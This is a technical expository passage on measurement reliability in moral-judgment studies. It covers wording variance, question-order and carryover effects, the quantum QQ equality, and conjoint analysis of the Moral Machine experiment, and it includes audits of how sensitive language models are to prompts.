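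These figures are for people's absolute scores. If the examiner only needs to rank people who all write on the same topics, a hard topic that lowers everyone's score equally doesn't affect the result. With three topics and two raters, Brennan gets 0.68 for absolute scores and 0.74 for the ranking.

When a learner wants to know how bad people think different acts are, the object of measurement is the dilemma. Suppose the same 1,000 people rate every dilemma, each in one randomly assigned wording. The variance is 0.50 between dilemmas, 0.20 between wordings of the same dilemma, and 1.30 for people's particular reactions to each dilemma together with random noise. (Some people also judge everything more harshly, but this affects all the dilemmas equally.) If there is only one wording of each dilemma, the coefficient is

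$$\frac{0.50}{0.50 + 0.20 + 1.30/1000} = 0.71$$

With ten wordings of each dilemma, the 0.20 becomes 0.02 and the coefficient rises to 0.96. The same formula gives these coefficients for other designs:

| Wordings per dilemma | 10 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Ten people who each read a different wording give a better estimate than a million people who all read the same one. Adding people without adding wordings reduces only the contribution of the 1.30, which is already negligible with 1,000 people.

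A learner who has only one wording of each dilemma would see a variance of 0.70 between dilemmas and couldn't tell that 0.20 of it came from the wording. The learner would calculate a coefficient of 0.70/0.7013, or 0.998. Comparing one half of the participants with the other would also give false reassurance, because both halves read the same words. For the same reason, the correlation of 0.92 between Landy and colleagues' two samples doesn't show that new materials would have given similar results.

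To separate the two variances, the learner needs several wordings of at least some of the dilemmas. Suppose 100 people read each of ten wordings of a dilemma. After a correction for how harshly each person judges in general, the ten average judgments would have a variance of about 0.213. Differences between readers account for 1.30/100 = 0.013 of this, which leaves 0.20 for the wording.

If the learner instead treats the wordings as fixed, 0.998 is the correct coefficient, but it only describes how well the study measures people's judgments of these dilemmas in exactly these words.

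### Learning about people instead of dilemmas

The same data might help to identify which people are stricter than others, for example so that an AI system can adapt to its users. The object of measurement is then the person, and the best design is different. Suppose that people's general harshness has a variance of 0.30 and that each person rates 20 dilemmas. If everyone reads the same wording of each dilemma, the effect of the wording is the same for everyone and drops out of the comparison. The coefficient is

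$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 1.30/20} = 0.82$$

If each person instead gets a random wording, some people read more damning descriptions than others. The error variance rises to (0.20 + 1.30)/20, and the coefficient falls to 0.80. Randomizing over ten wordings, which greatly improved the estimates for dilemmas, therefore makes the estimates for people slightly worse. Asking each person about more dilemmas improves both figures, but recruiting more people improves neither.

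A learner might also want to know what one person thinks of one dilemma. That judgment includes the person's particular reaction to the dilemma, which is part of the 1.30 that the other two calculations treat as error. To separate this reaction from random noise, the learner would have to ask the person about the same dilemma more than once. People may remember their earlier answers, so repeated questioning is easier with AI models.

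### Variance components in people and AI models

*A variance component analysis of the moral circle* applies this kind of analysis to judgments about whether people, animals and other targets deserve moral concern. In two studies with 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, there was substantial variance between targets, between judges and in the interaction of the two. The interaction is the most awkward for a learner because it means that people disagree about which targets deserve more concern, as well as differing in how generous they are overall. A study with enough participants could estimate the average ranking very precisely even if many of them rejected it.

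The three components did not include wording. If a study describes each target in only one way, any effect of the description counts as a difference between targets, like the 0.20 included in the 0.70.

Researchers can easily ask an AI model the same question many times, which lets them separate more sources of variance. Besides the item and the wording, Messing distinguishes the model that does the rating, its temperature (a setting that controls how random its answers are) and the repeated run. In the safety ratings, wording had little effect on the average across models, but its interaction with the rating model contributed 12.4% of the variance, so a change in wording could alter how strict one model was relative to another. Disagreement between models about particular items contributed 16.7%.

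Messing used these estimates to compare designs. Using three wordings and three rating models instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Using five wordings, three models and eight runs of each combination would require 120 times as many ratings as the original design and reduce the standard error by only a further 5%. Repeated runs helped little because averaging over 141 items had already canceled out most of the noise between runs.

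These percentages describe the error of an average score, and they may be very different for individual answers. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, studied individual answers to questions with known solutions, such as multiple-choice science questions. They altered each question in several ways and recorded whether a model got each version right. A question adds the most to the variance due to the prompt when the model gets half of the versions right, and adds nothing when the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. For some models, the alterations accounted for up to half of the total variance.

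This is an upper limit, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and couldn't separate the effect of the alteration from random variation between runs. The result also depends on which alterations they included. Typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy across the multiple-choice tests by up to 6.5 percentage points, while paraphrases lowered it by at most 0.4. For GPT-5, the largest drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Newer models may be less sensitive.

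Messing found a much smaller effect of wording on one of the same tests. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% under four different prompts, and all the terms involving wording together contributed only 2.7% of the variance of the average. The two results are compatible because Messing used a narrower set of wordings, and because a change in wording can make some answers right and others wrong while leaving the average almost unchanged. Those changes still matter to a learner who needs verdicts on particular moral cases, even when they cancel out in the average.

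### When wordings are not exchangeable

Averaging over wordings in this way assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that they all measure the same thing and the learner has no prior reason to expect one to give higher ratings than another. The average over a sample of wordings is then a fair estimate of the average over the universe of framings.

Romanou and colleagues counted an alteration to a question as preserving its meaning if it didn't change the correct answer or remove information needed to find it. Of the cases they checked, 99.8% met this standard. Moral questions have no answer key, so a learner couldn't apply this test without already knowing the right verdicts. It would have to compare the facts stated in each version instead.

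It is hard to tell by reading whether paraphrases are exchangeable. For *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), Blumer, Kumar and colleagues had a language model expand the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" into 50 versions. They then had models choose between 200 pairs of names, in both orders and under all 50 versions, and did the same for numbers and fictional cities. Small changes to the question altered which features the models favored. Sometimes there was a plausible reason (asking which item a model would select first might favor the one that comes first alphabetically), but usually Blumer and colleagues could see no obvious one. None of these choices involved morality, but the results suggest that a learner shouldn't assume paraphrases are exchangeable because they look alike.

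Experts can sometimes predict how versions will differ. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to predict the effect of each set of materials, and the average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the results. Much of this correlation came from knowing which of the five questions would show an effect. But the scientists also had some success predicting which versions of the same question would give larger effects, so those versions were not fully exchangeable. When such differences are predictable, a learner can model them instead of treating them as random, as researchers also do with question order.

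Exchangeability also fails when wordings come in groups. Suppose that in the invented example, 0.15 of the 0.20 wording variance comes from whether a description is about saving or dying, and only 0.05 from the rest of the wording. A learner who writes ten paraphrases that are all about saving will expect a coefficient of 0.96. But the paraphrases reduce only the 0.05, so the true coefficient is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.15 + 0.005 + 0.0013), or 0.76. An automatic paraphraser that keeps the original frame would produce this kind of sample.

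Saving and dying may be the only two frames available, in which case they aren't a sample from a larger set. It then makes more sense to treat the frame as fixed and report the verdict under each than to write five paraphrases of each kind and average over them. In the disease problem, averaging over many paraphrases, half in each frame, would only make the uninformative 47% more reliable.

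## Trolley cases and opinion polls: modeling the order of questions

Two questions can be asked in only two orders, so a researcher can try both, but no one can try every possible wording. Order effects in trolley cases are also fairly regular. People judge the switch case more harshly after judging the push case, while judging the switch case first has much less effect on how they judge the push case. The ratings that O'Hara and colleagues collected show this pattern.

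Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in two comparison groups and in professional philosophers, whose field has debated these cases for decades. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tested whether philosophers could resist these effects when encouraged to reflect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and either the push case or a "drop" case, in which pulling a lever drops the man onto the track. They rated the cases in random order on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to think about other versions of the case and other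 ways of describing it.

| Case | Average when judged first | Average when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The midpoint of 4 means "neither good nor bad", so on average people rated flipping the switch as slightly good when they judged it first and slightly bad when they judged it second. Neither philosophical training nor the enforced reflection detectably reduced the order effects. Order affected philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or a stable opinion about it, about as much as it affected the others.

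Order also changed how many people seemed to draw a moral distinction between the cases. When the switch came first, 24% gave switching and pushing the same rating, and 45% did when the push came first. Many philosophers explain the distinction by the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed this doctrine after seeing the switch first, and 46% after seeing the push first. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so it is unclear whether order affects principles as well as verdicts.

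### Which verdicts move

*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that verdicts change only for normally acceptable acts, and only directly after a case in which people find the act unacceptable. The table mostly fits this rule, although pushing and dropping also became slightly more acceptable when they came second. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, describe a possible reason. The switch case is somewhat ambiguous because the diverted train might stop before it hits anyone, while in the push case the man has to die for the plan to work. People may interpret the ambiguous case in light of the clear one. Leloup and her colleagues found a similar one-way effect between two questions about the same act. Asking how wrong the act was influenced later answers about how much punishment it deserved, but not the other way round.

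Legal cases don't always follow the rule. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, asked people in England and Wales to decide pairs of cases. In one pair, a hospital patient wants to end his life so that doctors can give his organs to two other people. When the patient had multiple sclerosis, 62% of participants would have allowed this if they decided the case first, but only 39% if they had already decided the same case about a patient with depression. For the patient with depression, 21% would have allowed it if they decided that case first, and 9% if they decided it second.

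The other pair was about shipwrecked sailors who kill and eat one of the crew. In one version, the captain and the mate kill the sleeping apprentice. In the other, the crew draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. Participants rated the reasonableness of the defense in the apprentice's case at 51.5 out of 100 when they judged it first, but at 36.2 when they judged it after the captain's. The rating for the captain's case fell less, from 69.3 to 64.4, when it came second. In this pair, the rating of the less acceptable act changed more, and it moved away from the rating of the case before it. Survey researchers call this a contrast effect, as opposed to an assimilation effect, in which answers become more alike.

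A model of question order therefore has to let each case influence the other by a different amount and in either direction. It also has to allow for no influence, because Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found none between two questions about political solidarity in a German online panel of 874 people.

### The carryover model

Medical researchers have the same difficulty in crossover trials, in which every patient takes two treatments, half of them in each order. If the first drug is still active when the second treatment begins, its effect carries over. The usual model adds up three effects. For case $i$ in position $k$, directly after case $j$, the average verdict is

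$$Y = m_i + p_k + c_{j\to i}$$

where $m_i$ is the average verdict when the case comes first, $p_k$ is the effect of the position itself, whatever came before, and $c_{j\to i}$ is the carryover from case $j$. For the first case, the last two terms are zero.

The switch case rose from 3.2 to 4.2, so $p + c_{push\to switch} = 1.0$. (This is approximate because the 4.2 includes people who had judged the drop case.) The push case fell from 5.5 to 5.2, so $p + c_{switch\to push} = -0.3$. These two equations have three unknowns. If position has no effect, the carryover is 1.0 in one direction and −0.3 in the other, which is the familiar asymmetry. But if people judge every second case 0.35 points more harshly, the carryover is equally strong in both directions, at 0.65 and −0.65.

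To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need a third group that judges the switch after an unrelated case. If *Order effects in moral judgment* is right that verdicts change only directly after an unacceptable act, a general increase in harshness does not explain the change.

Counterbalancing removes the effect of position from the comparison but not the effect of carryover. The average difference between pushing and switching over both orders is

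$$(m_{push} - m_{switch}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(c_{switch\to push} - c_{push\to switch}) = 2.3 - 0.65 = 1.65$$

People who judged only one case would differ by 2.3 points. The other 0.65 comes from the questionnaire, and recruiting more participants wouldn't reduce it.

The counterbalanced average for the switch case alone is 3.7, which lies between the first-position and second-position verdicts. This average also depends on which other cases are in the questionnaire. In a random sequence of ten cases, the push comes directly before the switch only one time in ten, so the switch's average would be 3.3 if no other case affected it. Two researchers could therefore counterbalance perfectly, use identical wording and still get averages 0.4 points apart for the same act.

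### Using only the first answers

The simplest solution is to keep only each person's first answer. This gives the difference of 2.3 directly, but it discards half the data and makes it impossible to compare each person's two verdicts. If a person's ratings of the two cases correlate at 0.5, a researcher who uses only first answers needs four times as many participants for the same precision. For the roughly 700 people who saw the push case, the standard error of the difference would rise from about 0.06 to 0.12. That increase is small compared with the distortion of 0.65 that this method removes. The loss of precision is smaller still with AI models, because a researcher can ask each question in a new conversation.

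It is better to choose the analysis before seeing the data than to test for carryover and discard the second answers only if the test finds some. The statistician James Grizzle proposed this two-step procedure for crossover trials in 1965, but Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that it produces too many false positives, because the test for carryover is correlated with the comparison of first answers.

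A harder question is whether the first answer should count. Someone who has just thought about pushing a man to his death may notice that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger, which would make the second verdict better informed than the first. Or people may condemn the switch only because they have condemned the push and don't want to look inconsistent, which would be a reason to prefer the first verdict. The ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations. Troop and Lagnado tried to draw attention to the relevant considerations without a preceding case, and this did not reproduce the order effect. That is some evidence against the first explanation, though they may have highlighted the wrong considerations. But a wish for consistency can't explain the shipwreck result, where the verdicts moved apart.

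Judging a case in isolation can also hide things that people care about. In six experiments with 719 participants, Sager and co-authors compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who judged the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who judged them together rated the indirect killing as worse, probably because it is hard to tell whether a number of lives is large without another number to compare it with. A learner that uses only first answers would miss this reversal. Using only first answers is therefore another way of choosing a canonical presentation, and it needs to be justified like any other.

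### A model in which answering changes the respondent

The carryover model assumes that people already have a verdict on each case and that the preceding case disturbs it. Zheng Wang and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a model without this assumption. It uses quantum theory's rules for calculating probabilities, but none of its physics. In their model, answering one question changes the state of mind from which a person answers the next.

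Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, illustrate the effect of question order with a Gallup poll from September 1997. Half of 1,002 Americans were asked whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then the same about Al Gore. The other half were asked about Gore first. Clinton got 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second, while Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between them was therefore 18 points when comparing answers to the first question, but only 3 points when comparing answers to the second.

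In the simplest version of the model, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. Each question is a pair of perpendicular lines through the arrow's starting point, one for "yes" and one for "no". The lines for Gore are at an angle to the lines for Clinton. A perpendicular dropped from the arrow's tip to the "yes" line lands some distance from the starting point, and the square of that distance is the probability of a "yes". By Pythagoras' theorem, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

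Once the person has answered, the arrow turns to the line for that answer, and the next question starts from there. Wang and Busemeyer give an example in which the first-position probabilities are 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore, and the two "yes" lines are 45 degrees apart. After either answer about Clinton, the arrow is at 45 degrees to both of Gore's lines, so the probability of trusting Gore is 0.50. In the opposite order, the probability of trusting Clinton is also 0.50. The gap between the politicians therefore disappears in second position, whereas in the poll it only narrowed.

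The model also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the particular angles. If the "yes" lines are an angle $\theta$ apart, then the "no" lines are too. Whatever the first answer was, the probability that the second one matches it is $\cos^2\theta$. The angle from Clinton to Gore is the same as the angle from Gore to Clinton, so the total probability of matching answers must be the same in both orders:

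$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, yes}) + P_{AB}(\text{no, no}) = P_{BA}(\text{yes, yes}) + P_{BA}(\text{no, no})$$

This is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". In the example, 35% say yes to both and 15% say no to both when Clinton comes first. When Gore comes first, the figures are 48% and 2%, so both pairs add up to 50%.

The equality also holds when the state of mind has more than two dimensions. Write $A$ for the operation that projects the arrow onto the "yes" answers to the first question, and $B$ for the same operation for the second. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so $AA = A$. The probability of matching answers then depends on the arrow only through

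$$ABA + (1-A)(1-B)(1-A) = 1 - A - B + AB + BA$$

and the right-hand side stays the same when $A$ and $B$ trade places.

The equality has no adjustable numbers, so researchers can't make it hold by fitting the model to the data. In the Gallup poll, 77.9% of respondents gave matching answers in one order and 77.5% in the other. A single poll of this size is a weak test, because chance alone would often produce a difference of two or three points. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, therefore tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and two laboratory experiments. They report strong support for it.

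The share of people who answer both questions alike thus seems not to depend on order, at least in these surveys. A learner can use this share to estimate how closely the two questions are connected, but not how many people trust Clinton. According to *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, order effects are not biases that researchers should correct. That conclusion is reasonable if the quantum model is right, because people would then have no pair of verdicts before they answer for a better study design to recover.

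### Other explanations of the equality

The success of the equality doesn't show that the quantum model is right. In 2018 David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder argued that models with ordinary probabilities can produce the same pattern. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives a simple example. With probability $r$, a respondent just repeats the first answer. Otherwise the respondent answers the second question as if it had come first. If the first-position "yes" rates are $u$ and $v$, the probability of matching answers is

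$$r + (1-r)\,[uv + (1-u)(1-v)]$$

which is the same in both orders. With $r = 0.42$, this model predicts that Clinton will get 58% and Gore 60% in second position, almost exactly what Gallup found. It doesn't fit the poll perfectly, since it predicts that 71% of respondents will give matching answers when about 78% did. But some people trust politicians more than others, which makes matching answers more common. Kang proves that a population made up of different kinds of people satisfies the equality if each kind does and the mix of people is the same in both orders. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance.

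Wang and colleagues considered a repetition model and rejected it. If everyone has the same tendency to repeat, the order effect should be proportional to the gap between the two first-position rates. Across the surveys, the correlation between the order effect and this gap was only 0.04. This rules out a uniform tendency to repeat, but not a population in which the people who repeat themselves also differ in their opinions.

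The quantum model has its own problem with repeated questions. Suppose someone calls Clinton honest, answers the question about Gore and then hears the Clinton question again. Most people would repeat their earlier answer. But in the model, answering the Gore question moves the arrow onto one of Gore's lines, so in the 45-degree example the person has an even chance of calling Clinton dishonest. Khrennikov and colleagues (2014) showed in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* that the standard quantum rules can't allow both order effects and stable repeated answers to the same questions.

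Ozawa and Khrennikov (2019), in *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology*, solve this by letting an answer change the state of mind in more complicated ways. But Kang notes that some models of this more general kind violate the equality. The original model can't accommodate repeated answers, but it had to predict the equality, so the surveys are stronger evidence for it than for the general theory.

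### Why one-way carryover breaks the equality

Trolley cases should be a hard test for the equality because the influence between them is so lopsided. Here is an invented example in which people say whether each act is acceptable:

| Order | Both acceptable | Only switching | Only pushing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, then push | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Push, then switch | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 |

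The share of people who give the same verdict on both cases is 0.40 in the first order and 0.65 in the second, so the equality fails by 0.25. Approval of pushing is 25% in both orders, but approval of switching falls from 85% when the switch comes first to 60% when the push comes first. The difference comes from people who would approve only of switching if asked about it first, but who condemn both after condemning the push. When the switch comes first, nobody who approves of it feels similar pressure to approve of pushing. The equality would hold if another 25% of people approved of pushing in that order.

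More generally, if nobody accepts pushing while rejecting switching, the share of mismatched verdicts in each order is the approval of switching minus the approval of pushing. The equality then holds only if moving from first to second position raises approval of pushing by exactly as much as it lowers approval of switching. In the 2015 experiment, only 2% of participants rated the switch as worse than the other case. If yes-or-no verdicts follow the same pattern, the equality fails when order has a large effect on approval of only one case.

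Neither Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study nor Wang and colleagues' tests the equality on trolley verdicts. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the share of people who gave switching and pushing the same rating rose from 24% to 45%. This looks like a failure of the equality, but the equality is about yes-or-no answers, and two different ratings on a seven-point scale can both mean "wrong". Wang and colleagues had yes-or-no answers, but to attitude questions in surveys.

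Troop and Lagnado collected yes-or-no verdicts on pairs of cases that resemble moral dilemmas. They didn't test the equality, but their published counts allow a rough check. In the organ donation cases, suppose that everyone who allowed the request from the patient with depression also allowed the one from the patient with multiple sclerosis. Then 47% of participants who judged the multiple sclerosis case first gave the same verdict on both cases, compared with 82% of those who judged the depression case first. For the equality to hold, 18 of the 21 people who allowed the depression request when it came first would have had to refuse the multiple sclerosis request, which is hard to believe.

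The shipwreck cases don't require this assumption, because Troop and Lagnado report that 37% of participants, about 74 of 202, gave different verdicts on the two cases. Given how many people convicted in each case, at least 68 must have given different verdicts, so only about three can have convicted the captain's killers while acquitting the apprentice's. Depending on which order those three saw, verdicts matched for 71% to 77% of the people who started with the apprentice and for 49% to 56% of those who started with the captain. The equality fails by at least 15 points, more than chance would usually produce. Both samples were small and the questions were about law, so the test is worth repeating with ordinary moral verdicts. But the equality probably doesn't hold for moral judgments in general, and a learner shouldn't rely on it to correct for order.

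### Language models and saturated answers

In July 2026 Kang applied the equality to a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old opinion surveys, three were survey pairs with the names replaced, and five were new. Kang read the model's probability for each permitted answer directly instead of sampling many answers, then put each possible first answer into the conversation and read the probabilities for the second question.

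With a tolerance of 0.02, the equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs. Kang warns against taking this as evidence about how the model makes judgments. For 17 pairs the answers were saturated, meaning that the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements. When Kang asked the model to answer eight of the pairs as an average American of the time, seven were still saturated.

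When answers are this close to certain, the equality can hold or fail for uninteresting reasons. For one pair, the model answered "no" to both questions in one order. In the other order, it answered "yes" to both with 39% probability and "no" to both with 61% probability. Its two answers always matched in both orders, so it satisfied the equality perfectly despite a large order effect.

Arbitrary labels also mattered. Kang had the model answer most questions with the letter A or B and repeated each test with the letters swapped. For the questions about Clinton and Gore, the equality failed by 0.56 in one direction with the first labeling and by 0.92 in the opposite direction with the second. Averaging the two gives a failure of only 0.18, which doesn't describe the model's behavior under either labeling.

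In a poll, a "yes" rate of 50% usually reflects disagreement between people. A single model's probabilities reflect how likely it is to give each answer under one prompt, and Kang recommends checking that they are not saturated (close to 0 or 1) before treating them like survey results. The audit covered one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. But the check takes little effort, and without it a learner could easily treat a model that almost always gives the same answer as a population that agrees.

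## The Moral Machine: separating moral factors by randomized design

Pushing a man in front of a train differs from flipping a switch in several ways. The push involves physical contact, and it works only if the man dies. A learner can't tell from the ratings alone which of these differences matters, but it can if the experiment varies each feature separately. The largest moral experiment of this kind is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

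In every scenario the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. The website shows the two outcomes as pictures and asks "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor clicks one. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 types that include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a criminal and a cat.

The scenarios vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, fit or unfit, female or male, and higher or lower social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A session has 13 scenarios, two for each of the six character factors and one with entirely random characters. Excluding the random ones,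 there are about 26 million possible scenarios.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In scenarios that set a younger group against an older one, visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time, an advantage of 49 percentage points. The preference for sparing people who cross legally was moderate, and the preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weak. Visitors favored leaving the car on its course by only 6 points, or about 53% to 47%.

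The visitors were not a representative sample. About 70% were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues compared the 492,921 visitors who answered questions about themselves by gender, age, income, education, politics and religion. None of these groups reversed any of the nine preferences.

### Averaging over the other features

In sociology, a vignette is a short description of a case, and a factorial survey is a study that systematically combines the details of vignettes. The story about Cindy's cocktail, with its six combinations of intent, outcome and cause, is a small example. A conjoint experiment usually applies the same idea to choices between two profiles, such as two job applicants or two groups of pedestrians, with randomly assigned features. Companies have long used conjoint experiments to find out which product features attract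 customers, and political scientists now use them to study attitudes to candidates and immigrants.

The usual result is an average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one of its features changes, averaged over all the other features and over the respondents. Suppose a car has to hit one of two pedestrians. For each pedestrian, one coin toss decides between a child and an elderly person, and another decides between crossing on green and crossing on red. An invented set of results might show these survival rates:

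| | Crossing on green | Crossing on red |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 75% | 60% |
| Elderly person | 45% | 20% |

Being a child adds 30 points to the survival rate of pedestrians who cross on green and 40 points for those who cross on red. The AMCE of age is the average of the two, 35 points. Crossing legally adds 15 points for children and 25 for adults, so its AMCE is 20 points.

If all the children had crossed on green and all the elderly people on red, the gap would have been 55 points, and no analysis could have divided it between age and legality. The coin tosses prevent this. The 35 points is still an average, so the effect of age in a particular scenario may differ. The average also depends on how often each combination appears, which the designer chooses.

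The Moral Machine could not combine its factors as freely because, for example, passengers can't cross the road illegally. An analyst who pooled all the scenarios would compare passengers with pedestrians who were sometimes breaking the law, and disapproval of jaywalking would look like a preference for passengers. Awad and colleagues therefore compare passengers and pedestrians only in scenarios without crossing signals.

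The size of an AMCE also depends on which profiles are paired. If half of the scenarios about age had paired two groups of the same age, the groups in those scenarios would have survived half the time on average. The overall survival rate would then have been about 62% for the young and 38% for the old, and the AMCE would have fallen from 49 points to about 25 with no change in people's preferences. AMCEs are useful for comparing factors within a design, but a learner shouldn't treat them as absolute measures of how much people care about each factor.

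### Screen position and earlier scenarios

Randomization can remove some effects of presentation in the same way it separates moral factors. The Moral Machine randomizes which outcome appears on the left, so a habit of clicking on the left doesn't favor the young or the old. It also randomizes the order of scenarios within a session. Awad and colleagues estimated every AMCE separately for each side of the screen and for each of the 13 positions in the session. For each AMCE, the estimates were similar and always had the same direction.

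That may seem surprising given the large order effects in trolley cases. One reason could be that the website plays a short animation between scenarios to help visitors clear their minds. The check is also fairly weak, because it averages over whatever scenarios came before. If seeing a child die makes people more protective of the young in the next scenario, and seeing an elderly person die makes them less so, the two effects can cancel out. In the carryover model, the check can detect an effect of position $p_k$ but can miss carryover $c_{j\to i}$ that raises some verdicts and lowers others.

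Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, propose a test that can detect such effects. If earlier scenarios have no influence, replacing each visitor's previous scenario in the dataset with another random one would predict the current choice just as well. The analyst trains an algorithm to predict choices, measures how much the previous scenario helps, and repeats this with many random replacements. If only one of 99 replacements helps at least as much as the real scenario, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02, because the real scenario counts as one of the 100.

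The test for screen position works similarly. The analyst swaps left and right in randomly selected pairs and moves each answer along with the profile the respondent chose. If position doesn't matter, the altered data should look like the original. Both tests rely only on the randomization, which the experimenter controls. A poor prediction algorithm makes the tests less likely to find an effect, but it doesn't produce extra false positives.

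This approach can also find effects that an AMCE misses. In an earlier experiment, 1,583 Americans chose between pairs of political candidates. The AMCE of gender was not distinguishable from zero for congressional candidates, and the researchers concluded that gender discrimination was limited to presidential elections. Ham and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that gender did affect the choices for Congress. Being a woman may have helped candidates with some voters, or in combination with some policies, and hurt them with others.

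A learner who wants to study framing faces an extreme version of this problem. A conjoint experiment can easily randomize the wording of the question as another feature, but both profiles in a pair share the same wording. Suppose people spare the young 75% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. The young appear on the left half the time, so the left-hand outcome gets 50% of the choices under either wording. A learner who checks only whether wording changes the left-hand share will find no effect. To find one, the learner has to estimate the AMCE of age separately for each wording. The difference between the two estimates reflects the interaction between content and wording, $(ma)_{cw}$ in the basic model.

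With 40 million decisions, a test of this kind would detect even trivial effects. A learner therefore also needs the effect sizes, which a p-value doesn't show.

### Swapping the profiles

Randomizing the sides doesn't make people consistent. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published political science experiments with new participants. After comparing five pairs of profiles, each participant saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. On average, only 77% chose the same profile both times, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across the experiments. Participants don't seem to have recognized the repeated pair, since none of the 9,472 people across all the project's surveys reported noticing a repeat.

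Inconsistent answers make an AMCE too small. Suppose that everyone really prefers one profile in each pair, but reports the opposite preference with probability $\tau$. Two answers to the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2.$$

If 75% of the answers agree, $\tau$ is about 0.15. Errors also pull every observed share towards one half. When a true share $s$ of people prefer a profile, the share who choose it is

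$$s(1-\tau) + (1-s)\tau = \tau + (1-2\tau)s.$$

An AMCE is a difference between two such shares, so the first $\tau$ cancels out and the observed effect is $1-2\tau$ times the true one. With an error rate of 0.15, this factor is about 0.71, and an observed effect of 0.20 implies a true effect of 0.20/0.71 = 0.28.

If the error rate is the same for all profiles, the correction enlarges every effect by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Clayton and colleagues found little evidence that consistency depended on which profiles people compared. But it did differ between people, and was often lower among younger and male respondents, which matters when researchers compare groups. Suppose the AMCE of some feature is 0.30 in a group with 90% agreement and 0.27 in a group with 75% agreement. The corrected effects are about 0.34 and 0.38, so the second group cares more about the feature.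 In the eight repeated experiments, the correction reversed about 5% of the differences between groups.

The Moral Machine's comparisons between countries could have this problem. If visitors from one country clicked more carelessly, all nine preferences would look weaker there. But carelessness can't explain the whole pattern Awad and colleagues found. A cluster of mostly Latin American countries showed a weaker preference for humans over pets than other countries, but stronger preferences for sparing women and the fit.

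The website almost never shows anyone the same scenario twice, so nobody can measure its visitors' consistency directly. Clayton and colleagues also describe an indirect method. They compare answers to pairs of tasks that differ in many features with answers to pairs that differ in fewer, then extrapolate to pairs that don't differ at all. In their eight experiments, this gave estimates close to the direct measurements.

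The correction assumes that people who change their answer after the swap do so through random error. If instead a quarter of the participants always choose the left-hand profile and the rest are perfectly consistent, nobody makes a random error. Agreement is still 75%, though, so the correction again turns an observed effect of 0.20 into 0.28. The people who always choose left contribute nothing to the observed effect, because each feature appears equally often on the left and on the right. The effect among everyone else is therefore 0.20/0.75, or 0.27. This is close to the corrected figure, but it describes only three quarters of the participants, and the data don't show what the others value.

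Researchers can check for this by repeating some pairs without the swap, since people who always choose left would then give the same answer twice. Clayton and colleagues did this in three more surveys, and in two of them agreement was slightly lower without the swap, whereas a habit of choosing one side would have made it higher.

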